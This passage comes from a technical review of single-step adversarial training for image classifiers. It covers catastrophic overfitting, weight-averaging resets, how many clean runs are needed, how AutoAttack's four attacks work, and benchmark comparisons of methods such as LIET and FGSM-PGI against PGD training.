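Collapse happens too fast to show up in most training logs. Pan retrained plain FGSM with the benchmark's settings and saved the weights every 25 batches. Robustness fell within about 75 batches, which is about a fifth of an epoch (49,000 images in batches of 128, or 383 batches).

Collapse comes with only a short warning. Pan found that the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before collapse. In an FGSM run by Teymourian and colleagues, the image gradients before and after the attack step began to diverge around batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. Checking only once per epoch will probably miss both signals. The epoch-level statistics that Pan tried gave a warning in only 3 of 11 collapsed runs.

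Collapse is also hard to detect from the training loss. Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed weights, recomputing the training attack along the way. The loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD-10 lost 69–77% of its value. Because the loss changes so little, minimizing it does almost nothing to undo the collapse. Pan therefore describes collapse as the weights drifting in a direction that barely affects the loss.

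Averaged weights follow this drift slowly. Over the 100 batches in which the current weights' accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, the averaged weights' accuracy stayed between 44% and 46%. Pan first had to recompute the statistics that the network's batch-normalisation layers use to rescale signals, because with outdated statistics the averaged weights score no better than guessing. Anyone who repeats the measurement without this step could wrongly conclude that the averaged weights had collapsed too.

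Slow drift makes averaging useful, but it also lets averaging hide collapse. In the training curves released with the benchmark, Pan found 11 CIFAR-10 runs in which the current weights collapsed. The benchmark has 63 CIFAR-10 runs (21 methods with three seeds each), so this is at least one in six. In seven of the 11, the averaged weights did not collapse within the 100 epochs. In the other four, they collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights did, which leaves plenty of time for the selection rule to find a good checkpoint. Averaging gave weaker protection on CIFAR-100, where the averaged weights eventually collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could identify.

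### Resetting to the average

If the current weights collapse while their average stays robust, one remedy is to replace them with the average. After each epoch, Pan compares the current weights' PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images with the best so far. If it is more than 8 points lower, Pan resets the weights to the average and continues training. Each run can have at most five resets, at least three epochs apart.

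With this rule, the base method finished four CIFAR-10 runs without a collapse. The runs scored between 50.19% and 50.61% under AutoAttack, and their mean was within 0.1 percentage points of averaged PGD's score.

The drop from two collapses in four runs without the rule to none in four with it is weak evidence that the rule prevents collapse. If the rule made no difference and two of the eight runs were bound to collapse, both would be among the four without the rule 21% of the time (6 of 28 possible pairs). The rule triggered in only one of the four runs that used it (three times according to the paper's text, four according to its results table). Another seed collapsed without the rule and survived with it, but the rule never triggered in the surviving run, so the reset cannot have prevented the collapse. Pan observes that adding measurements during training alters the random numbers and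 changes which seeds collapse. Two runs with the same seed are therefore not always a matched pair.

A more convincing test used a single seed with two trigger levels. The runs were identical through epoch 18. With a trigger of 8 points, the reset came at the first abnormal epoch and the run ended at 50.61%. With a trigger of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, when the average already included some of the drift, and the run ended at 7.94%. In this test, both the reset and its timing mattered. Resetting at epoch 18 regardless of validation accuracy also worked, giving 49.99%.

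Pan set the trigger at 8 points because healthy runs never fell more than 6.5 points below their best, while every observed collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6. This gap comes from the same small set of runs that the rule is meant to protect, and it may not exist for a new dataset or method. Setting the trigger too low seems safer than setting it too high. At 5 points the results hardly changed, and at 3 the rule made unnecessary resets, but the three runs still scored between 49.90% and 50.54%. A trigger of 12 points saved only one of two runs.

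The method also works only if the average it resets to is good. In plain FGSM training the average itself drifts away, and resetting to it gave 38.34%, about the same as the benchmark's result with checkpoint selection.

One of the two collapsed runs of the base method would have escaped the rule. At the end of training, its PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images was still 59.2%, so a selection rule based on validation accuracy would keep the model. Its accuracy on the test images was only 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation distribution, which is surprising for images held out of training. Part of the gap could instead come from the weaker PGD-10 attack missing the collapse. Running PGD-50 on the validation images would help to separate the two explanations. The clearest warning was the run's clean accuracy of 92.6%,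 compared with 79–81% in the healthy runs.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose each run collapses with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n runs all survive is

(1 − p)ⁿ

After n runs without a collapse, a one-sided 95% bound rules out every rate at which such a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. The highest rate that remains possible is

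p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four runs, 0.05^(1/4) is 0.473, so the collapse rate could be as high as 53%. Pan gives this figure as a limitation of the reset experiments. Three runs, the usual number in this literature, leave room for an even higher rate:

| Runs, none collapsed | Highest collapse rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |

Ruling out a rate above 5% therefore takes 59 runs without a collapse. If one run does collapse, the total rises to 93. At the benchmark's speed, 59 N-FGSM runs on CIFAR-10 would take about 32 hours, the same time as 16 runs of averaged PGD. That is practical for a small network on CIFAR-10 but much less practical for larger images. Runs on different datasets or at different budgets can't be pooled into one large sample, because the collapse rate can differ between them, as it seems to for N-AAER.

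Some claims need fewer than 59 runs. If a strong attack reliably exposes failed models, a user can discard them and train again. At a collapse rate of 20%, this takes 1.25 runs per usable model on average, and single-step training may still take less compute than multi-step training. A claim that a method "prevents" collapse needs many more runs, and so does any plan to train a model once and deploy it without a strong test. The calculation also assumes that the experimenter notices every collapse. An experimenter who checked only validation accuracy under PGD-10 would have missed the run that ended at 59.2%.

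### What to report

A paper that claims parity should list the robust and clean accuracy of every seed, for both the final weights and the selected checkpoint. It should state how many runs collapsed, the rule for counting them, and whether the count refers to the current or the averaged weights. It should identify the attack and the images used to choose the checkpoint. Zhao and colleagues come close to this standard by reporting two checkpoints and a count of stable runs, but they give one accuracy per checkpoint instead of one per seed.

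## Choosing an attack strong enough to test the claim

An image is truly robust if no perturbation within the budget makes the network misclassify it. An attack that finds such a perturbation proves that the image is not robust. An attack that fails proves nothing, because a better attack might have succeeded. Accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound:

accuracy under attack = true robust accuracy + missed share

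The missed share is the share of test images that have an adversarial example within the budget which the attack did not find. In a comparison of two models, the errors combine like this:

measured lead = true lead + (missed share, single-step − missed share, multi-step)

If the attack misses equally many images on both models, the errors cancel and even a weak attack gives the right difference in robust accuracy. But there are good reasons to expect it to miss more images on the single-step model.

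### Why the error can favour single-step training

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the point the training attack reaches. This loss can fall because the network becomes robust or because of gradient masking, in which the network's gradients lead the attack to a harmless point. Masking is easier against a one-step attack than a ten-step attack, because each additional step recomputes the gradient and can correct the attack's direction.

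Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, moved images along the FGSM direction and recorded the network's predictions along the way. After collapse, the network classified many images correctly at the full distance ε, the only distance single-step training had tested, but wrongly at some shorter distance. Their collapsed RS-FGSM model had 84.5% clean accuracy, 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.1% under PGD-50-10.

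PGD-50 exposes a complete failure, but it can still overstate the robustness of single-step models by a few points. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, accuracy is 2.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-50 for plain PGD training, and 3.7 points lower for averaged PGD training. The gap is larger for all nineteen fast methods, ranging from 4.4 to 14.7 points. Using PGD-50 instead of AutoAttack would therefore have made every fast method look better relative to either multi-step reference.

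The bias does not always appear, because a multi-step model can lose as much accuracy under a stronger attack as a single-step model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compares the accuracies of published models under AutoAttack with those in the original papers. The single-step RS-FGSM model of Wong and colleagues fell from 46.06% to 43.21%, and the multi-step PGD model of Mądry and colleagues fell by almost the same amount, from 47.04% to 44.04%. The two models use different networks, and their original figures come from different attacks, so the comparison is poorly controlled.

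### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because many published defences had looked robust only under badly tuned attacks. Its settings are fixed, so the experimenter cannot weaken it by accident. An image counts as robust only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail on it.

The first attack is APGD on the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. APGD is PGD with an automatic step size. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and Croce and Hein found that its loss usually levels off after a few iterations whatever that size is, so a thousand iterations can be hardly better than fifty. APGD starts with a step of 2ε and adds some momentum from the previous step. With 100 iterations, it checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on, at shrinking intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the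 last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved then. After halving, it continues from the best point so far.

A better step size does not help if the loss itself gives no direction. A network produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities p. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

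∇CE = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

When the network is almost certain of the correct class y, 1 − p_y and every other p_i are close to zero, and so is the gradient. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so its small size would not matter in exact arithmetic. On a computer, however, the smallest values round to zero and lose their sign.

Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy. PGD on the cross-entropy loss was nearly useless because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant made the attack far more successful, even though it doesn't change the network's predictions. APGD did no better on the original logits, leaving accuracy at 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%.

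The second attack, targeted APGD, avoids this problem by using a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a wrong class t that the attacker wants the network to choose, the loss is

DLR(t) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next three have 8, 6 and 4. For the class with 8, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.4, because the factor cancels. The same multiplication raises the gap between the top two logits from 2 to 200, and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.

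Targeted APGD runs 100 iterations towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. Trying the classes separately makes the attack stronger: switching APGD from the untargeted to the targeted DLR loss reduced the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' RS-FGSM model from 46.64% to 43.22%.

The third attack, targeted FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, rather than the one that maximizes loss within the budget. For each of nine target classes, it treats the boundary with the correct class as flat and moves towards it. The attack succeeds if the perturbation it finds fits within ε. FAB uses gradients of the logits rather than the cross-entropy loss, so it can work where that loss has flattened. On one heavily masked CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 59.1% under APGD on cross-entropy, 33.6% under targeted APGD and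 31.2% under FAB. All four attacks together reduced it to 29.4%, lower than any alone, because they fooled partly different images.

Square Attack, the fourth, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that move the network's scores closer to an error, for up to 5,000 tries. It is usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10, but misleading gradients do not affect it. Croce and Hein tested the attacks on a defence that makes the network's output discontinuous. FAB failed on every image, targeted APGD left 32.3% of images correctly classified, and Square left 20.4%.

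AutoAttack improves on PGD's loss and step size, and the new loss generally matters more. Across 43 models, the best fixed-step version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced average accuracy to 54.8%. APGD with the same loss reduced it to 54.0%, and APGD with the untargeted DLR loss reduced it to 48.5%.

### Rankings that AutoAttack reverses

The April 2026 benchmark contains two clear reversals on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one involving LIET and the other SSAT, which Kim and colleagues proposed to stop collapse. SSAT takes one gradient step, tries several distances along it, and trains on the shortest perturbation that fools the network.

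| Training | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Drop from PGD-50 to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.7 |
| LIET | 56.69% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 6.0 |
| PGD, plain | 48.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 2.0 |
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 13.1 |

LIET leads averaged PGD by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 0.5 under AutoAttack. AutoAttack found adversarial examples for many images on which PGD-50 had failed, and this lowered LIET's accuracy by 2.3 points more than averaged PGD's. Seed noise does not explain the change. With three runs per method, the PGD-50 lead is twelve times its standard error, and a 95% interval for the AutoAttack deficit runs from about 0.2 to 0.8 points.

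LIET is one of seven fast methods that score above averaged PGD under PGD-50, although one of the seven leads by only 0.01 points. None of them scores above it under AutoAttack. Someone who tested only with PGD-50 could have concluded that seven single-step methods beat multi-step training.

The correction is small for LIET, which still reaches parity on robust accuracy within a one-point margin. It is much larger for SSAT, which leads plain PGD by 5.2 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 6.0 under AutoAttack, at nearly the same clean accuracy (84.8% against 85.4%).

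Adding PGD steps does not reveal this. Going from 10 steps to 50 lowers SSAT's accuracy by only 0.9 points, about the same drop as for averaged PGD. Accuracy that levels off as steps are added shows only that PGD has found nearly all the adversarial examples it can, and other kinds of attack may still find more.

### What might cause the drops

Pan and Yao conclude that PGD alone may overestimate robustness, but they do not test why. They report AutoAttack's combined result without the accuracy under each of its four attacks, so it isn't clear which attack caused the drop in SSAT's accuracy.

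Vanishing cross-entropy gradients are the best-tested mechanism in general because of the experiment with divided logits, but nobody appears to have run that experiment on LIET or SSAT. There is also reason to doubt that the gradients vanish here, because a network that met the benchmark's label-smoothing targets of 0.64 and 0.04 would have a gap of ln(0.64/0.04), or 2.8, between the correct logit and the rest. That gap is much too small for the gradient to round to zero.

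Label smoothing could mislead PGD in another way. If the network meets its smoothed targets, the cross-entropy gradient becomes

∇CE = 0.04 × Σ (∇z_i − ∇z_y), summed over the nine wrong classes

This is an equally weighted sum of nine directions, one towards each wrong class. An image may be vulnerable in only one of them, say from "cat" to "dog", and the other eight then steer the attack away from it. Targeted APGD follows one direction at a time and would not have this problem. The argument is plausible but untested. It also cannot be the whole explanation, because Pan and Yao apply the same smoothing to every method and the drops still range from 2.0 to 14.7 points. To explain that range, smoothing would have to affect some training methods much more than others.

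The closest thing to a test in these papers is inconclusive. Pan lowered the smoothing factor to 0.25 in a single CIFAR-100 run and saw little change in AutoAttack accuracy, but did not report PGD accuracy for that run, so the size of the drop is unknown.

The original SSAT results suggest that something in the benchmark's recipe contributes to the larger drop. Kim and colleagues measured 33.7% accuracy under PGD-50-10 and 32.2% under AutoAttack, a drop of 1.5 points, compared with 13.1 in the benchmark. Their PGD-7 model dropped by 1.1 points. They don't mention label smoothing, but they also used a different learning rate, 200 epochs and ten restarts in the PGD attack, and Pan and Yao wrote their own version of SSAT. Any of these differences could contribute. But the benchmark's SSAT model is more robust under AutoAttack than the original, at 38.3% against 32.2%, so a larger drop doesn't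 necessarily mean a less robust model.

Two experiments would distinguish between the explanations with fairly little compute. The first runs AutoAttack's four attacks separately on the existing SSAT and LIET models. If targeted APGD accounts for the drop and cross-entropy APGD does not, the loss function is the cause. If Square does better than both, the gradients are misleading. The second retrains SSAT, LIET and averaged PGD without smoothing and measures the drops again.

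### Attacks that are too weak or too similar

An iterative attack with very few steps can make a network look more robust during a collapse. Pan tested a collapsing network with PGD-3, using steps of 2/255, and robust accuracy appeared to rise to 86%, while PGD-10 broke the same network. The attack's limited reach cannot explain the rise, because it was the same before the collapse. Three such steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255 from its starting point, less than the 8/255 budget.

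Pan sketches a possible explanation. A network can increase the gap between its top logit and the others without changing any of its answers. This makes the loss very flat around each image, so a short attack stalls while a longer one eventually crosses the flat part. This has not been shown to happen in a full-sized network. Whatever the cause, collapse would look like a sudden improvement to someone monitoring for it with PGD-3.

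PGD-10 can also fail to reveal a collapse. Pan found a collapsed checkpoint with 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images and 7.5% under AutoAttack. An accuracy of 43.2% would look normal for a mediocre single-step method.

Adding steps to an attack does not help if every attack relies on the same gradients. Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, at a budget of 4/255. They tested the networks with a 50-step PGD attack and with SPSA, which estimates a direction from the loss on many randomly altered copies of the image instead of using the network's gradients.

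| Training | PGD, 50 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 58% | 2% |
| FGSM with added noise, unclipped | 64% | 3% |

The second method resembles N-FGSM with half the default noise. Both models had almost no robustness, but a 50-step PGD attack barely revealed this. When Schwinn and colleagues inserted a layer that adds learned random noise to the input, accuracy under SPSA rose to between 74% and 78%, and the lowest accuracy under either attack was at least 67%.

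Schwinn and colleagues trained no multi-step model on Fashion-MNIST, so their experiment does not show that PGD training would have avoided the problem. The result also may not generalize, because the networks were small, the images were simple, and the SPSA test used 1,000 images. The experiment does show that single-step training can produce a model that withstands a long gradient attack but fails completely against a gradient-free one, so a comparison needs at least one attack of each kind.

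### A test procedure

The procedure below starts with the tests that need the least compute, so that a collapsed model fails early. Both the single-step model and the multi-step reference should go through the full procedure with identical settings.

1. Measure clean accuracy, then accuracy under FGSM, PGD-10 and PGD-50-10 at the same budget. They should fall in that order. FGSM accuracy above clean accuracy is a strong sign of collapse, as in the 95.1% and 84.5% of Kim and colleagues. A large gap between FGSM and PGD-10 is a weaker sign, since Pan saw gaps of 15 points in healthy runs. In the collapsed checkpoint that scored 43.2% under PGD-10, the gap was 31 points. The PGD steps must also add up to at least 2ε, enough to cross the whole budget from a random start.

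2. Run all four AutoAttack components on the whole test set. On 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, three times the difference between LIET and averaged PGD. On 10,000 images it is 0.5. It is tempting to skip FAB and Square, because on Pan's healthy models they changed the result by at most 0.02 points. But the experimenter does not yet know whether the model is healthy, and that is what the test is for.

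3. Check that a stronger attack lowers accuracy. Going from 10 to 50 steps should cost little. It cost LIET, SSAT and averaged PGD less than a point each. The one ELLE run that probably collapsed would have scored about 47% under PGD-10, 42% under PGD-20, 37% under PGD-50 and 3% under AutoAttack. An accuracy that is still falling at 50 steps means that the attack has not finished.

4. Raise the budget and check that accuracy keeps falling. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise. At 128/255 the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, and no network can then get more than 10% of a balanced ten-class test set right. If accuracy under the attack stays well above that, the attack is failing. It is worth trying shorter FGSM steps too, since a collapsed network may resist the full step and fail at half of it. Kim and colleagues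 checked 100 distances per image, but a handful would catch a gross failure.

5. Compare Square with the gradient attacks, each run separately on all images. Some implementations skip images that an earlier attack has already fooled, which gives the correct total but hides how Square performs alone. On CIFAR-10, Square normally does worse. It left 53.3% on the RS-FGSM model of Wong and colleagues, where targeted APGD left 43.2%, and the figures for Mądry and colleagues' model were 53.1% and 44.3%. If Square succeeds on images where the gradient attacks fail, and especially if it leaves a lower accuracy overall, gradient masking is the likely cause.

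The fifth check needs a baseline from the same dataset. Croce and Hein tested nine models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Square matched or beat the gradient attacks on all of them. On the PGD-trained model, it was two points stronger. A small advantage for Square is therefore normal on MNIST.

If a model fails any of these checks, its robust accuracy should not enter the comparison until someone has tested the model with a stronger attack. Repeating PGD with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000 will reveal vanishing gradients. Running Square with more queries and restarts helps when gradients are misleading.

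AutoAttack takes so much compute that it is worth running PGD-50-10 first. An image that survives all of AutoAttack takes 100 iterations of APGD, 900 of targeted APGD, 900 of FAB and 5,000 forward passes for Square. If each iteration counts as one forward-backward pass and each forward pass as a third of one, that is about 3,600 passes per image. For an N-FGSM model with 48% of 10,000 images surviving, the total is at least 17 million passes, compared with 9.8 million to train the model for 100 epochs. PGD-50-10 needs at most 5 million and is enough to reject most collapsed models.

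### What AutoAttack cannot prove

AutoAttack's result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a "minimal test" for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack left the discontinuous defence with 18.5% accuracy. When Croce and Hein gave Square 10,000 tries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. An attack designed for a particular defence may find more adversarial examples than any fixed set of attacks.

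Only a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. One MNIST model, at a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range, classified 93.96% of images correctly under AutoAttack, and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 points. The training methods compared here have no such guarantee. When LIET trails averaged PGD by 0.5 points, the order could reverse again if the share of vulnerable images that AutoAttack misses is more than 0.5 points higher for averaged PGD.

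A second strong attack can show whether a result depends on AutoAttack's design. The benchmark also uses constraint relaxation (CR), whose results on CIFAR-10 are within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's for every method except ELLE. Both reversals also appear under CR, where LIET scores 49.93% and averaged PGD 50.51%, while SSAT scores 38.32% and plain PGD 44.50%.

CR sometimes succeeds on images where AutoAttack fails. Plain PGD training on CIFAR-100 gave 20.81% accuracy under CR and 21.44% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack must have missed at least 63 vulnerable images in 10,000 on average. This error made the multi-step model look more robust than it was.

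However, CR cannot replace AutoAttack. For ELLE, accuracy was 39.8% under CR and 32.5% under AutoAttack. In the run that probably collapsed, it would have been about 25% under CR and about 3% under AutoAttack. The safest way to use both attacks is to record which images the model classifies correctly under each, and count only those it classifies correctly under both.

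## Results at the standard budget of 8/255

### The 2020 claim

Wong and colleagues first claimed that single-step training matches PGD training, after using RS-FGSM to train a CIFAR-10 classifier to about 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. Until then, most researchers had considered FGSM training ineffective against multi-step attacks.

The speed came partly from the single step and partly from a faster training schedule. The learning rate rises in a straight line from zero to a peak over the first half of the run and falls back to zero over the second half, and much of the arithmetic uses half-precision numbers. Wong and colleagues set the peak separately for each method, as high as it would go without making the training loss diverge. The six-minute run used a single graphics card. Their main comparison used longer runs and a PGD-50-10 attack with steps of 2/255:

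| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| RS-FGSM, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| PGD-7, as published in 2017 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,966 min |
| PGD-7, with the faster schedule | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

The multi-step model in the last row is the fairer reference for RS-FGSM, because Wong and colleagues trained both with the same network and speed-ups and tested both with the same attack. It scores 4.6 points higher than RS-FGSM. The case for parity instead relies on comparing RS-FGSM's 46.06% with the 45.80% from Mądry and colleagues, who used a different network and an easier attack, with 20 steps and no restarts.

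The speedup also depends on which PGD-7 model is used for comparison. RS-FGSM trained about 400 times as fast as the published model but only 5.7 times as fast as the new one. Most of the apparent speedup came from techniques that also make PGD training faster.

Even in the last row, the training lengths differ. Dividing the total times by the time per epoch gives about 39 epochs for PGD-7 and 29 for RS-FGSM, so a little of the gap may come from PGD-7's longer training.

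The best evidence for parity in the 2020 paper comes from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where Wong and colleagues used networks small enough that they could compute exact robustness by mixed-integer programming. They trained one network with RS-FGSM and one with 40-step PGD, both at a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range. At a test budget of 0.1, the exact robust accuracy was 96.8% for RS-FGSM and 96.7% for PGD. The calculation used no attack, so the match is not the product of a weak one. At a test budget of 0.3, the exact calculation took too long, and RS-FGSM was 1.1 points behind under a PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, RS-FGSM matched the PGD result of 2017 but not the results that Wong and colleagues could get from PGD training in 2020.

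### The 2022 retest

De Jorge and colleagues trained every method with one recipe, based on the cyclic schedule of Wong and colleagues. They used PreActResNet-18, 30 epochs for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 15 for SVHN, and averaged over three seeds. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD-50-10, with training and testing both at 8/255:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
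|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 84.05% / 46.08% | 55.26% / 0.01% | 94.46% / 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 80.58% / 48.12% | 54.90% / 26.46% | 89.56% / 45.63% |
| GradAlign | 81.90% / 48.14% | 56.53% / 25.80% | 90.10% / 43.85% |
| PGD-2 | 81.41% / 49.58% | 55.80% / 27.38% | 94.63% / 20.68% |
| PGD-10 | 80.71% / 51.33% | 54.79% / 28.55% | 89.67% / 53.95% |

RS-FGSM scored 46.08% on CIFAR-10, almost identical to the original 2020 result of 46.06%, so the original measurement was sound. PGD-10 training scored 51.33%. This 5.3-point gap is about 25 times its standard error, but some of it may reflect a trade-off with clean accuracy, which was 3.3 points higher for RS-FGSM. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, RS-FGSM collapsed to essentially no robustness.

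Comparing N-FGSM with PGD-10 shows more clearly how much the extra steps improve robust accuracy, because the two methods' clean accuracies are within 0.13 points of each other on all three datasets. N-FGSM's robust accuracy is lower by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10, 2.1 on CIFAR-100 and 8.3 on SVHN. The gap is largest on SVHN, where clean accuracy is highest, so one step may not be enough even when the classification task is easy.

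PGD-2 training closes about 45% of N-FGSM's gap on both CIFAR datasets, where it looks like a good compromise if 1.5 times the computation is feasible but 5.5 times is not. On SVHN, however, its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 18.56 over three seeds, which suggests that training collapsed in at least one of them.

De Jorge and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on models trained with N-FGSM and GradAlign, which scored 44.36% and 44.11% on CIFAR-10, about four points lower than under PGD-50-10. They did not run it on models trained with PGD-10, so their results don't show whether the gap between single-step and multi-step training is wider or narrower under the stronger attack.

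A less prominent experiment in the same paper came closer to parity. De Jorge and colleagues took the penalty terms from GAT and from NuAT, another single-step method, and added each to N-FGSM. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under PGD-50-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 76.75% | 50.98% |
| NuAT | 73.22% | 50.10% |
| N-FGSM with GAT's penalty | 78.28% | 51.80% |
| N-FGSM with NuAT's penalty | 74.61% | 51.12% |
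| PGD-10 | 80.71% | 51.33% |

GAT's penalty raised N-FGSM's robust accuracy by 3.7 points, slightly more than the 3.2-point gap between plain N-FGSM and PGD-10. The combined method is level with PGD-10 on robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 2.4 points lower. De Jorge and colleagues presented this as an improvement to N-FGSM and sensibly didn't claim parity with PGD-10, since they didn't test these models with AutoAttack or give PGD-10 the same penalty. The result does suggest that if single-step training is to match multi-step training, much of the improvement will come from penalties.

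### What the stronger methods add

The single-step methods that come closest to PGD in the April 2026 benchmark all add something to the basic FGSM step.

LIET, as already described, removes label information from the perturbations and compares the network's outputs on the original and altered images.

FGSM-PGI saves gradient information from previous epochs so that its single step can continue the search begun in them. It also penalises the distance between the network's outputs at the starting point and after the step.

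NuAT alters each image by adding random noise and then taking one gradient step. It computes the difference between the network's outputs on the original and altered versions of each image, and puts these differences in a matrix with one row per image in the batch. Training penalises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which shrinks as the two sets of outputs become more alike.

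### AutoAttack results on three datasets

The table gives Pan and Yao's results for these methods and for averaged PGD, the stronger of their two PGD references:

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet: clean | Tiny-ImageNet: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged | 82.36% | 50.49% | 57.62% | 26.90% | 48.07% | 19.77% |
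| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 50.47% | 26.64% | 44.80% | 19.88% |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89% | 56.61% | 26.29% | 47.89% | 19.55% |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 53.22% | 24.86% | 47.50% | 18.79% |
| GAT | 85.10% | 49.15% | 65.52% | 22.06% | 57.33% | 11.33% |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 52.63% | 14.41% | 26.63% | 10.20% |

LIET, FGSM-PGI and FGSM-FUAP are the only three of the benchmark's nineteen fast methods that score within one point of averaged PGD on every dataset. LIET's score on Tiny-ImageNet is the only one above averaged PGD's. FGSM-FUAP, which starts its perturbations from a pattern designed to fool the network on many images at once, trails by 0.7 to 1.0 points.

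A fixed margin in points becomes more lenient as accuracy falls. One point is 2% of the reference's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 5% on Tiny-ImageNet. N-FGSM's deficit shows no clear trend as a share of the reference's accuracy (5.4%, 7.6% and 5.0%), although in points it falls from 2.7 to 2.0 and then 1.0 as the datasets get harder.

### Comparing the differences with their standard errors

Three runs per method leave some uncertainty in each average. If two methods have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over n₁ and n₂ runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

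SE = √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

On CIFAR-10, LIET and averaged PGD both have a standard deviation of 0.15, so the standard error of their difference is √(0.0225/3 + 0.0225/3), or 0.12 points. LIET trails by 0.50 points, about four standard errors. On Tiny-ImageNet, the standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.16, which gives a standard error of 0.11 points. LIET leads by 0.11 points, only about one standard error.

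The next table gives each method's difference from averaged PGD in points, with its size in standard errors in brackets:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIET | −0.50 (4.1) | −0.26 (2.1) | +0.11 (1.0) |
| FGSM-PGI | −0.60 (6.1) | −0.61 (4.5) | −0.22 (2.0) |
| N-FGSM | −2.72 (10.8) | −2.04 (7.2) | −0.98 (9.5) |
| GAT | −1.34 (10.9) | −4.84 (45) | −8.44 (86) |
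| NuAT | −0.39 (2.9) | −12.49 (6.6) | −9.57 (35) |

With three runs per method and similar spreads, a difference needs to be about 2.8 standard errors, rather than the usual two, to be significant at the 95% level. LIET's deficit on CIFAR-10 is significant by this standard, but its deficit on CIFAR-100 and its lead on Tiny-ImageNet are not. If the Tiny-ImageNet lead of a tenth of a point is real and the spread stays the same, showing it at three standard errors would take about 25 runs of each method.

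Checking that the whole confidence interval lies inside the chosen margin is a better test of parity than finding no significant difference, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a large gap. For LIET, the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 0.2 points behind on CIFAR-10, from 0.6 behind to 0.1 ahead on CIFAR-100, and from 0.2 behind to 0.4 ahead on Tiny-ImageNet. All three intervals fit within a one-point margin. FGSM-PGI's intervals also fit, although the one for CIFAR-100 extends to 0.98 points behind.

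LIET ranks higher than FGSM-PGI under AutoAttack on every dataset, but FGSM-PGI is the better candidate for parity when clean accuracy is also considered. LIET's clean accuracy is lower than averaged PGD's by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 7.2 on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 it is no more robust. FGSM-PGI's clean accuracy is lower by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on Tiny-ImageNet. If losses of up to one point of robust accuracy and three points of clean accuracy are acceptable, FGSM-PGI qualifies on all three datasets and LIET only on CIFAR-10. However, FGSM-PGI uses a lot of memory.

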